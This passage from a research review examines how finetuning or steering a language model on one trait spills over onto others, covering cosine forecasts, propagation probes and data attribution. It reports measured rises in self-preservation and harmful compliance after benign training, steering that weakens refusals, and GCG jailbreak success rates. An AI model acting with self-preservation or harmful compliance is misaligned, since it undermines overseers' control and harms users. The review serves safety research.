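How much finetuning on one trait changed another was a poor predictor of the reverse effect after supervised finetuning (0.18) but a fairly good one after reinforcement learning (0.56). For example, finetuning on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but finetuning on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Finetuning on spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43. Finetuning on power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12, and finetuning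 on narcissism hardly changed it.

Drift alone can produce this pattern. Suppose every training run raises compliance with harmful requests by 0.6 and leaves cooperation unchanged. Training on cooperation then raises compliance by 0.6, while training on compliance has no effect on cooperation. The trait-specific part of spillover could still be symmetric.

The first-order approximation suggests another reason, which could also explain why reinforcement learning was more symmetric. Let ∇s_A and ∇s_B be the gradients of the model's scores on the two traits. Reinforcement learning used the judge's trait score as the reward, so a small step on A goes roughly along ∇s_A and changes the score on B by η ∇s_A·∇s_B. A step on B changes the score on A by the same amount.

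Supervised finetuning instead lowers the loss on fixed answers, so a step on A moves the weights along −g_A and changes the score on B by −η g_A·∇s_B. A step on B changes the score on A by −η g_B·∇s_A, which need not be equal. Suppose ∇s_A = (1, 0) and ∇s_B = (0, 1). If the answers for A also show some of B, −g_A might be (1, 0.5), while −g_B is (0, 1) because the answers for B show nothing of A. Training on A then raises B by half as much as it raises A, but training on B leaves A unchanged. Actual training takes several steps and doesn't follow the plain gradient, so this explanation remains untested.

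A cosine is symmetric, so it can't match an asymmetric matrix perfectly. If the two cells of each pair correlate at r, the best symmetric forecast is their average, which correlates with the individual cells at √((1 + r)/2). With r = 0.18, this limit is 0.77, though the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. Asymmetry alone therefore can't explain why the forecast from human traits, which is also symmetric, reached only 0.32.

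### Benign traits that raised concerning ones

Some of the asymmetric effects matter for safety. Finetuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Agreeableness and care for the user each fell by 0.52, so the models had not simply become more obliging. The forecast from human psychology had the opposite sign for these effects, and its correlation with the measurements across all the effects of cooperation training was −0.44.

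Part of the rise in compliance is probably drift, since training Qwen3.5-9B on other traits raised compliance by 0.56 on average. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 0.84, which is an average over all three models. Still, a developer who trains a model to cooperate gets the whole rise, including any part due to drift.

Finetuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10. Self-preservation was also the concerning trait that benign training raised most often. The sentience result has some practical relevance because developers may allow or even encourage models to make such claims. *Consciousness Cluster*, which also finetunes models to say they are conscious, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 already says it may be conscious. It tests the finetuned models on topics absent from the training data, including being shut down and having their reasoning monitored.

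Mirrored effects are only weakly correlated (0.18), so a developer can't reliably find the traits that raise self-preservation by training one model to be more self-preserving and seeing which other traits change. This method would miss many of the benign traits that raise self-preservation when a model is trained on them.

Most side effects were smaller than the intended change. Across 237 successful runs of all four methods, including 21 that finetuned a model to show less of a trait, the average change in the other traits was typically 0.27 times the change in the target trait. Runs that changed the target more also tended to cause more spillover (rank correlation 0.45). Some individual side effects were large. For example, finetuning on certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2.

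### Groups of traits in behaviour and in activations

Traits that rise and fall together across many runs may have a common cause. Hunter and colleagues looked for such groups with factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many correlated measurements by a few underlying factors. They used 19 of the traits and subtracted each method's average effect, which removes most of the drift. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance:

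- Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy rose together.
- Agreeableness and caring about the user rose together, while punitiveness and spitefulness fell.
- Honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics rose together.

The same factors appeared in all three models. The loadings of each factor in one model had a cosine of at least 0.92 with the average of the other two models, while only 5% of shuffled datasets gave a cosine above 0.58. However, these factors describe all four methods together, and the successful runs of ordinary finetuning alone supported only one or two factors.

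In an appendix, the researchers tested whether groups found in behaviour also appear in activations. They used an earlier model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with a somewhat different set of 24 traits and an earlier analysis that found six factors. They calculated the finetuning shifts of 24 models at layer 31, using 50 neutral prompts.

All 276 cosines between pairs of shifts were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. A shared axis carried about 52% of each shift's length, so even unrelated training would produce shifts that look similar. We can write a shift of length 1 as

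0.52**u** + 0.85**w**,

where **u** is the shared axis and **w** is a perpendicular vector of length 1 that depends on the trait. The squares of 0.52 and 0.85 are about 0.27 and 0.73, so the cosine between two shifts is

0.27 + 0.73 cos(**w**₁, **w**₂).

The cosine is 0.27 if the trait-specific parts are unrelated and 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46 if they are exactly opposite. A cosine of 0.27 is 17 standard deviations above chance for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, but here it would not indicate that two traits have anything in common.

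Two traits can partly oppose each other even when the cosine between their shifts is positive. If both shifts have the average share of **u**, the lowest observed cosine, 0.09, corresponds to a cosine of about −0.25 between the trait-specific parts. Exactly opposite trait-specific parts would give an overall cosine of −0.46, and no pair came close to that.

The researchers then removed the shared axis and looked at traits that the behavioural factors place at opposite ends, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. These pairs were no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68). The comparison with random pairs was needed because subtracting the average from each of the 24 shifts makes the cosines between the remainders slightly negative, about −0.04 on average if the remainders have equal lengths. Only one of the six behavioural factors, empathy, reappeared in the activations more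 clearly than expected by chance. Results at two earlier layers were consistent with this.

This is fairly strong evidence against using raw cosines between finetuning shifts to measure how related two traits are, but weaker evidence that activations contain no information about spillover. The "opposite" traits were opposite only statistically; honesty and utilitarian ethics, for example, are not natural opposites. Training a model to show more and then less of the same trait would be a better test. The appendix also compares the cosines with groups of traits rather than with the cells of the spillover matrix, so it gives no correlation to compare with the 0.58 for drift. A trait that changes activations only on relevant questions could also be hard to detect in an average over neutral prompts.

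It is also unclear where the shared axis comes from. It may be the activation counterpart of drift, but at least some of it could come from the format that all 24 datasets share. The traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* partly reflected the format of the training data. Shifts from the neutral datasets, which have the same format, would help separate the two explanations.

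### Transfer between tasks

Spillover between skills is also hard to predict from similarity. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) finetuned the pretrained model Llama 3.2 3B with rank-64 LoRAs, training each on 10,000 examples from one dataset and testing it on ten tasks. The table shows some of the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, Magicoder contains code, and the last three columns are review classification tasks.

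| Trained on | GSM8K | Magicoder | Flipkart | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics problems) | +35.2 | −1.1 | −17.5 | −10.2 | −1.8 |
| Goat (arithmetic) | +3.6 | +0.1 | −5.7 | −6.4 | +1.6 |
| Magicoder (code) | +9.4 | +7.8 | +7.4 | −3.7 | −0.3 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | −0.5 | −1.0 | −57.7 | +5.9 | +2.1 |
| Flipkart (product reviews) | +4.8 | +0.3 | +29.1 | +6.9 | +25.7 |
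| Amazon (product reviews) | +3.2 | +0.9 | −23.6 | +29.5 | +17.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | +3.0 | +0.6 | +22.0 | −0.4 | +40.0 |

Training on code helped with mathematics, but not the reverse. Training on Flipkart product reviews raised accuracy on Amazon product reviews by 6.9 points, while training on the Amazon reviews lowered accuracy on the Flipkart reviews by 23.6 points.

Krishna and colleagues compared this transfer with how similar the datasets were in writing style and meaning, measured with text embeddings. Neither kind of similarity consistently matched the gains on GSM8K. MNLI was very similar to MetaMath on both measures but didn't improve mathematics, while Flipkart improved it despite a very different style. Like Sridharan and colleagues' sentence embeddings, these measures use only the text, so the result doesn't show that gradients or activations would also fail.

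Less obvious properties of the data, such as answer length and label proportions, explained some of the transfer better than subject or task did. Code helped more with GSM8K than arithmetic did, possibly because code answers are about as long as worked solutions to mathematics problems, while Goat's arithmetic answers are much shorter. About 81% of Flipkart's reviews are positive. When the researchers raised the share of negative reviews to 50% without changing the subject or task, accuracy on IMDB after training on Flipkart fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, which removed three quarters of the original gain.

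Label proportions also affect how to read the matrix. A model that called every Flipkart review positive would score about 81%, not far below the 85.6% the model scored after training on film reviews. After training on MNLI, it scored 5.9%, close to the 4.9% it would get by calling every review neutral. The 57.7-point loss may therefore reflect a change in which labels the model chooses more than a lost ability to recognise sentiment.

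### Limits of direct measurement

Hunter and colleagues tested every run on 3,683 questions. Even with one answer per question, this required about 884,000 answers, and the judge had to assess each one. Adding a 25th trait for one model and method would require one more training run and 49 more tests, because the 24 existing finetuned models would need testing on the new trait and the new finetuned model would need testing on all 25.

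But a developer with one dataset needs only one row of the matrix. Training the model on 50 examples for seven steps and testing it on 24 traits may be easier than validating a geometric forecast. A geometric forecast could save more work when a training run takes a lot of compute or when the developer must choose among hundreds of datasets.

The measurements are also uncertain because Hunter and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of trait, method and starting model, so they can't estimate how much a cell would change with another random seed. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports an extreme case of variation between runs. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B by reinforcement learning and let the model choose its own reward. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with two wordings of the request for a reward.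 Some of the trained models claimed human-like feelings, one was loyal to "the Party", and another wrote hyphenated nonsense. Supervised finetuning on fixed answers should vary much less, because the model doesn't set its own target. The correlation of 0.71 between models also suggests that random variation did not dominate Hunter and colleagues' results.

A separate experiment gives another reason for concern about Krishna and colleagues' matrix. They trained one model on Amazon reviews with correct labels and another on reviews with deliberately wrong labels, and the two scored similarly on other tasks. But the model trained on correct labels scored 3.3% on GSM8K and 48.7% on IMDB, while the Amazon model in the main matrix scored 13.0% and 69.1%. If these last two models were trained the same way, differences between runs can be larger than many of the transfer effects in the matrix.

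The judge is another source of error. When Hunter and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 rescore 1,200 answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original scores over all traits together, but as low as 0.69 for individual traits. They checked agreement with people only informally. Two language models may share a bias, such as treating a warm tone as a sign of caring, and training that changed only the tone would then appear as spillover onto caring. In reinforcement learning, the same judge supplied the reward and measured the result, so a model could learn to write answers that this judge overrates.

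Perhaps the hardest problem is that training answers rarely show only one trait. The filter removed only questions whose answers differed on more than one unintended trait, so those with answers that differed on one could stay. If many of the cooperation answers also complied with dubious requests, the models would have learned compliance directly from the data, and the measured effect would not be generalisation in the usual sense. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate direct learning from generalisation.

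Data that targets no trait can still carry traits from the model that wrote it. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers written by three other models. They compared the changes in Llama's traits with the trait differences between each writer and the original Llama. The correlation was 0.90 for answers by Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for answers by GPT-4.1-mini, but only 0.38, no better than chance, for answers by Nemotron. Developers face the same problem. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* proposes a method for finding which part of the finetuning data gave Gemini a trait, and studies behaviours such as blackmail and refusing to believe that the year is 2026.

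Mixed data also makes geometric forecasts harder to evaluate. If the cooperation answers contain compliance, their activations should project strongly onto a compliance direction, and the projection difference would correctly predict that compliance will rise. The forecast would be useful to a developer, but it would have detected a trait already in the data, which a careful reader or a judge model might also have found. To test whether geometry can predict spillover onto traits that the data doesn't show, researchers would first need to score the training answers on every trait and then compare the geometric forecast with those scores.

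## Steering experiments that compare cosine similarity with measured side effects

Steering changes a model's activations, not its weights, so its side effects are evidence about finetuning only by analogy. In Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's tests, a gradient step did not move activations along the matching steering vector. But steering requires no training runs, so researchers can measure spillover among dozens of behaviours and compare cosine similarity with thousands of measured side effects.

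In at least one setting, steering and finetuning had the same side effect. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin et al., 2026) trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone did not make the models show the second habit. Finetuning them to show only the first habit then made the second appear in 23% to 93% of test answers, depending on the model and character. Instructing one of the models to show the first habit produced the second 45% to 56% of the time, and steering could also produce it. The researchers deliberately created these links between habits, so steering and finetuning may have the same side effects less often when links arise in ordinary training.

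### A spillover matrix for 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B and measured 67 behaviours, ranging from writing tests for code to showing empathy and refusing risky requests. They filled in each row of the matrix in five steps:

1. They built a steering direction from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it.
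2. They found the widest range of steering strengths over which the text stayed coherent.
3. They generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths in that range.
4. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line relating each score to the steering strength, then averaged the 96 slopes.

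The average slope multiplied by the width of the range gives the total change in score. If a behaviour's mean score rises steadily from 2.0 at the lowest strength to 2.4 at the highest, the cell is +0.4. The prompts included ambiguous requests, coding problems, complaints from angry customers and borderline-harmful questions, because a behaviour such as refusal can appear only in response to prompts that might elicit it.

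To test whether a cell's average slope differed from zero, the researchers divided it by its standard error (the standard deviation of the 96 slopes divided by √96). Each model had more than 3,000 cells, so a 5% threshold alone could produce about 150 false positives. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant cells to 5%. They counted a behaviour as steerable only if its direction reliably changed that behaviour. This left 52, 52 and 47 steerable behaviours in the three models, though they still measured spillover onto the others.

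Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about twice the smallest effect the test could detect. Some were much larger, such as the 1.09-point rise in initiative when Gemma-3-4B was steered towards explaining its policies clearly. In a small control, steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

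A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In this pattern, steering that made answers more elaborate tended to increase initiative, examples and explanation together and to reduce brevity. But 43% to 50% of the significant effects came more from other patterns than from this one, so predicting only how elaborate answers will become would miss much of the spillover.

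### How well cosine similarity matched the matrix

Ong and colleagues tested whether the cosine between two steering directions predicted the effect of steering one behaviour on the other. They left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a straight line from cosine to effect on the remaining pairs, and used it to predict the effects for pairs that included the omitted behaviour. They also tried variants of the cosine. One removed the component that all the steering directions share. Another, *whitening*, rescaled the activation space so that directions in which activations vary a lot counted for less. The table gives the share of variance explained.

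| Model | Raw cosine | Shared component removed | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.1% | 5.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.9% | 23.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | 2.9% | 19.4% |

Cosine similarity carries some information, since shuffled data almost never predicted side effects as well. But the best variant differed between models. Whitening worked best in the two Gemma models, and the raw cosine worked best in Qwen. Removing the shared component greatly improved the forecast in one model and ruined it in another. The researchers also picked the best variant after seeing the matrix, which would be impossible in a real forecast.

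Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, found a similar dependence on the model when steering 300 individual sparse-autoencoder features in each of four models. Forecasts from the features' geometry and other statistics beat forecasts that used only how often or how strongly a feature was active. The most useful statistic in GPT-2-small was how much other features crowded a feature's direction, but in Gemma-2-2B it was the geometry of the encoder, the part of the autoencoder that detects features. Duan measured how far the effects spread to other features but did not measure changes in judged behaviour.

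#### Pairs with opposite effects

The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, but the side effects of steering often depended on which direction was steered. Among pairs with significant effects in both orders, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. Ong and colleagues retested 182 of these pairs with a stricter test that required both effects to hold, and 174 passed.

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness (how fully an answer covers the relevant points) increased uncertainty disclosure (how openly the model states its confidence and the gaps in its knowledge), but steering towards uncertainty disclosure reduced thoroughness. Perhaps a fuller answer has more room for caveats, while an answer that dwells on what the model doesn't know covers less of the subject. A positive cosine would predict that each behaviour raises the other, and a negative cosine that each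 lowers the other, so either sign would be wrong about one of the two effects.

Finetuning also produced asymmetric spillover in Hunter and colleagues' experiments, but asymmetry probably isn't the main reason the cosine predicted so poorly here. A symmetric forecast can match only the symmetric part of a matrix. The rest, the antisymmetric part, made up 35% to 41% of the matrices' squared size. This figure is somewhat too low because the calculation included each behaviour's effect on itself. But even if the true share were half, a perfect symmetric forecast could explain roughly half of the variation, far more than the cosine did.

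### Conflicting results on refusal

Developers who steer a model may check whether the steering direction overlaps with the model's *refusal direction*, assuming that a low cosine similarity means safety is unaffected. Ong and colleagues compared this cosine with the measured change in how strictly the model refused. The check would be useful only if the two were clearly positively correlated, but the correlations in the three models were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19, which rules out a moderate positive correlation but not a weak one.

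*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. In six models, steering vectors with a higher cosine similarity to the refusal direction led to fewer unsafe answers, with correlations of −0.78 to −0.96 on plain harmful requests. This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied distance from the training prompts.

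The second study used only nine steering vectors per model, but correlations this strong in all six models are very unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in what the two studies measured may explain more of the conflict. The second study counted unsafe answers to harmful requests, whereas the 67-behaviour study averaged the strictness of refusals over six sets of prompts, five of which were not about harm. An effect that appears only on harmful requests would shrink in that average.

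Removing the refusal component from the nine vectors reduced their effect on safety by only 11% to 25% on average, so most of the effect did not depend on that component. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, two of the same researchers, Li and Kasneci (2026), therefore looked for a better direction to remove, optimising it so that its removal would restore refusals while preserving the steering vector's intended effect. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

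| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed | Optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

A single direction could account for most of the damage to safety, but it was not the standard refusal direction. A steering vector could therefore have a cosine of zero with the standard direction and still make the model less safe. Finding the direction that accounted for the damage required running the steered model on harmful requests, so the method repairs a vector but doesn't predict its side effects.

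### The propagation method

Steering acts at one layer, but later layers can turn the added vector before it affects the answer. Ong and colleagues estimated this with a method that uses only text from the unsteered model:

1. Collect 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers from the model. Record the activations at the layer where steering would act and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge score each answer on all 67 behaviours.
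2. Fit a linear map W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. For each behaviour *j*, fit a linear probe **r**ⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
4. To forecast the effect of steering along **v**ᵢ on behaviour *j*, compute (W**v**ᵢ)·**r**ⱼ.

The map estimates what the steering direction becomes at the later layer, and the probe estimates how much the resulting direction raises or lowers the judge's score. The forecast uses the steered behaviour's steering direction and the measured behaviour's probe, so it can change when the two behaviours swap roles.

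For example, suppose the steering directions for thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their probes are also (1, 0) and (0, 1). If W turns the first direction into (1, 1) and the second into (−1, 1), the forecasts are:

- steering towards thoroughness changes uncertainty disclosure by (1, 1)·(0, 1) = +1;
- steering towards uncertainty disclosure changes thoroughness by (−1, 1)·(1, 0) = −1.

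The steering directions have a cosine similarity of zero, so comparing them would not reveal either effect. The numbers are invented, but their signs match those measured in Gemma-3-4B.

Applying this method to finetuning would require a substitute for **v**ᵢ, because finetuning changes the weights instead of adding a known vector. A forecast of the shift that finetuning causes might work.

#### Comparison with other forecasts

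The researchers predicted each steered behaviour's whole row of effects without using its measured effects, then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and measured rows. They included only measured behaviours that the probes could detect reliably in unsteered text, which left 42, 37 and 46 of the 67. The table gives the average correlations.

| Forecast | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
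|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the behaviours' written definitions | Definitions | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Raw cosine | Steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | Steering directions | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | Unsteered text | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Propagation | Unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Average effect on the measured behaviour | Other rows of the matrix | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
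| Actual activation shift, read by the probes | Steering the model | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Row of the most similar steered behaviour | Other rows of the matrix | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Propagation was the best forecast that needed no steering. It also beat the raw cosine when the researchers instead held out a measured behaviour, though the difference was not significant in Gemma-3-4B. Its correlations were still well below 0.83 to 0.91, the highest that measurement noise would allow. They fell to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27 when the researchers scored all 67 measured behaviours, including those the probes could not detect reliably.

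In the Gemma models, most of the improvement over the raw cosine came from replacing the second steering direction with a probe. In Qwen, the probe alone did slightly worse than the raw cosine, and all of the improvement came from the map. The probe-only method still compares two directions in activation space, so part of the raw cosine's weakness comes from the choice of directions, since the direction that best produces a behaviour may not be the one that best detects it.

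The main remaining source of error is the probes, which were fitted to ordinary text and apparently don't work very well on steered activations. Replacing the map's estimate with the activation shift measured during steering clearly helped only in Gemma-3-12B, but refitting the probes on measured steering effects raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70.

#### Direction and size

Ong and colleagues also flagged the 10% of effects that propagation predicted would be largest. For these effects, propagation correctly predicted the direction (increase or decrease) 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time.

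This accuracy is not clearly better than that of cosine similarity. The raw cosine had the right sign in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest. In cells where both forecasts were available, propagation was more accurate by 1.4, 2.3 and 4.1 percentage points, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Propagation's clearer advantages are that it ranks the effects better and covers behaviours with no working steering direction, for which a cosine between steering directions is unavailable.

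Propagation was also worse than a simple average at finding the largest effects. For each steered behaviour, the researchers took the five measured behaviours with the largest predicted changes. When propagation made the predictions, 25% to 34% of these were among the largest tenth of measured effects. The figure was 42% to 54% when the prediction was each measured behaviour's average effect from the other rows of the matrix. This average is the counterpart of a drift forecast in finetuning. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of the effects, while the steered behaviour alone explained only 5% to 15%. Someone who has part of the matrix could therefore use the averages to choose which behaviours to check, and propagation to forecast the direction of change.

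Propagation does not predict how many points a score will change, and it is more reliable for a whole row than for any one cell. For two measured behaviours chosen at random, it correctly predicted which would rise more in only 58% to 62% of cases. The scores are also uncertain. A second judge model agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours, their ratings had a correlation of at least 0.70 with the judge's for only four.

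### How pooling tasks can create a misleading correlation

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested cosine similarity as a predictor of a narrower outcome, whether a steering vector built with one wording of a task works with another. The vectors were *function vectors*, the mean activation when the prompt contains worked examples of a task minus the mean when it does not. Adding such a vector can make a model perform the task without examples. Nadaf used six models and 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals or plurals, each with eight wordings. Testing each vector on the other seven wordings gave 56 ordered pairs per task in each model, or 4,032 in total.

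The task alone explained 40% to 58% of the variance in accuracy on the new wording. Adding the cosine between the two wordings' vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. How well the vector worked with its original wording was a much better predictor, correlating with accuracy on other wordings at 0.80 to 0.93. These results concern transfer within a task, not spillover onto other behaviours, but they are further evidence that similar directions can have different effects.

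An earlier study with only three tasks had found a correlation of −0.57 between cosine and transfer, as if more similar vectors transferred *worse*. With 12 tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.20 to 0.13, depending on the model. Pooling different tasks can produce such a negative correlation even when similarity helps within every task:

| Task | Cosine | Accuracy on the new wording |
|---|---|---|
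| First task, first pair of wordings | 0.8 | 0% |
| First task, second pair | 0.9 | 10% |
| Second task, first pair | 0.4 | 60% |
| Second task, second pair | 0.5 | 70% |

In this invented example, the pair with the higher cosine within each task also has the higher accuracy. But the correlation across all four pairs is −0.92, because the first task has higher cosines and lower accuracy than the second. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

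In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, the pooled correlation was −0.19, but the average correlation within a task was +0.14. Two tasks illustrate how this could happen. Averaged over the six models, the vectors for spelling a word backwards agreed more closely across wordings than those of any other task, but steering Mistral with them succeeded only 4% of the time. The vectors for naming an object's colour were among the least alike, yet steering with them succeeded 69% of the time.

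Pooling results across all pairs of steered and measured behaviours can mislead, because a forecast can score well by predicting only how much each measured behaviour shifts on average, whichever behaviour is steered. Ong and colleagues therefore subtracted each measured behaviour's average effect before scoring propagation on all 67 behaviours. Propagation's rank correlation fell only from 0.22 to 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.27 to 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B, so most of what it predicted was specific to the behaviour being steered.

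## Interventions that filter data or alter gradients using these signals

A score can correlate with spillover because something else affects both. Researchers can test the score more strongly by using it to change training, for example by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model. If spillover falls further than it does after they remove other examples, the score must have identified examples that contributed to the spillover.

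That comparison is necessary because almost any intervention can reduce spillover. Removing a fifth of the data or shrinking the gradient leaves the model with less training, which may be enough by itself. Three controls help:

- Removing the same number of examples at random shows the effect of having less data. Repeating the remaining examples keeps the number of training steps equal too.
- Filtering with a language-model judge shows whether a reader could have found the same examples from their text.
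- Altering the gradient along an unrelated direction shows whether the chosen direction matters. Researchers also need to check that the model still learns the target behaviour.

### Training-data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. One classic method, influence functions, estimates the effect of giving an example slightly more weight as

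−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ,

where φ measures the behaviour, ℓ is the loss on the example and H is the Hessian of the training loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for curvature, since the same push moves the parameters further where the loss is flatter. It takes too much compute for a large model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. TracIn (2020), the sum of gradient dot products mentioned earlier, leaves it out.

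In *What's in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson used gradient scores to look for ordinary finetuning examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers more than those of safe ones. A small, benign-looking subset accounted for much of the loss of safety.

### Ranking examples of bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested attribution scores by retraining. They finetuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, sampled its answers to 44 questions, and computed a gradient that contrasted misaligned answers with aligned ones. They scored each training example by the cosine between its gradient and the contrast gradient, and also with an approximation to influence functions, which corrects for curvature. The two scores gave similar results, so the correction added little.

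The researchers then removed 20% of the examples in different ways, training 12 models for each filter.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Least harmful, according to the classifier WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. Repeating examples to keep the number of training steps constant hardly changed the results for the influence scores. All the examples were bad advice, so the ranking could not have worked just by separating good advice from bad. Minegishi and colleagues' activation-based filter may have worked that way, by separating good code from bad. *Concept Influence* likewise reports that examples within one category differ in how strongly they induce a trait.

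Removing the most influential 20% of training examples lowered misalignment by only five points, which suggests that many examples contribute. Some of the differences in misalignment also reflect how well the model learned the target behavior, giving bad career advice. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the least influential 20%, the rate of bad career advice fell from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

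The scores worked best in the model that produced them. Computing them required a model already trained on the full dataset, so researchers could use them to improve the next training run but not to predict the results of the first.

### Tracing misalignment back to insecure code

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues developed a compressed gradient for much larger datasets in *Follow the Gradient*. For each example and layer, they

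1. use fixed random matrices to shrink each token's input activation and output gradient to 32 numbers each, then multiply and add these to get a 32 × 32 matrix;
2. approximate that matrix by the product of two vectors, **u** and **v**, which together have 64 entries;
3. compare two examples by calculating (**u**·**u′**)(**v**·**v′**) and adding the results over the layers.

The result is the dot product of the two compressed gradients. It has the same form as the gradient comparison for edited facts, which multiplies the similarity of the inputs by the similarity of the errors.

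The researchers use only the last four transformer blocks, which made the calculation about 92% faster in their test. They also leave out curvature, arguing that they only need to rank the examples. Curvature can change a ranking, but leaving it out is reasonable because Paulo and colleagues' two scores gave similar results.

They first tested the method on 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples from Betley and colleagues' experiments. They took two models already misaligned by insecure code, collected clearly misaligned answers to non-programming questions, and scored each code example by its average gradient similarity to those answers. The table gives the AUC for separating insecure from secure code, both in the misaligned models and in the same models before finetuning.

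| Model used for gradients | Source of misaligned answers | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |

The score separated secure from insecure code well in the misaligned Mistral, but only slightly better than chance in the misaligned Qwen. Before finetuning, when a warning would be most useful, the score was weak in Qwen and tended to rank secure code above insecure code in Mistral, with an AUC of 0.431. This reversal was small but consistent, since the standard error of a chance AUC is only about 0.005 with this many examples.

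Transfer between models was also unreliable. Using Qwen's answers hardly changed the result in the finetuned Mistral, but using Mistral's answers in the finetuned Qwen gave secure code the higher score about 75% of the time. In that case, a developer who removed the highest-scoring examples would mostly remove the secure ones.

Even the 0.865 doesn't show that the gradients identify the cause of the misalignment. The finetuned model had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, so familiarity with the code could also separate their gradients. A model finetuned on the educational version of the insecure code would be a useful control. Reddy and colleagues also did not retrain the models without the highest-scoring code, so this test is correlational.

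### Filtering a million training examples

The same researchers did retrain after filtering Tulu 3, a popular finetuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They used the small model Qwen 3 0.6B to compare its gradients with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from a safety dataset, which took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe answers, called the remainder SafeTulu, and trained four larger models on it.

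The table shows how often a jailbreak attack called GCG succeeded. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request to make the model comply. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
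| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

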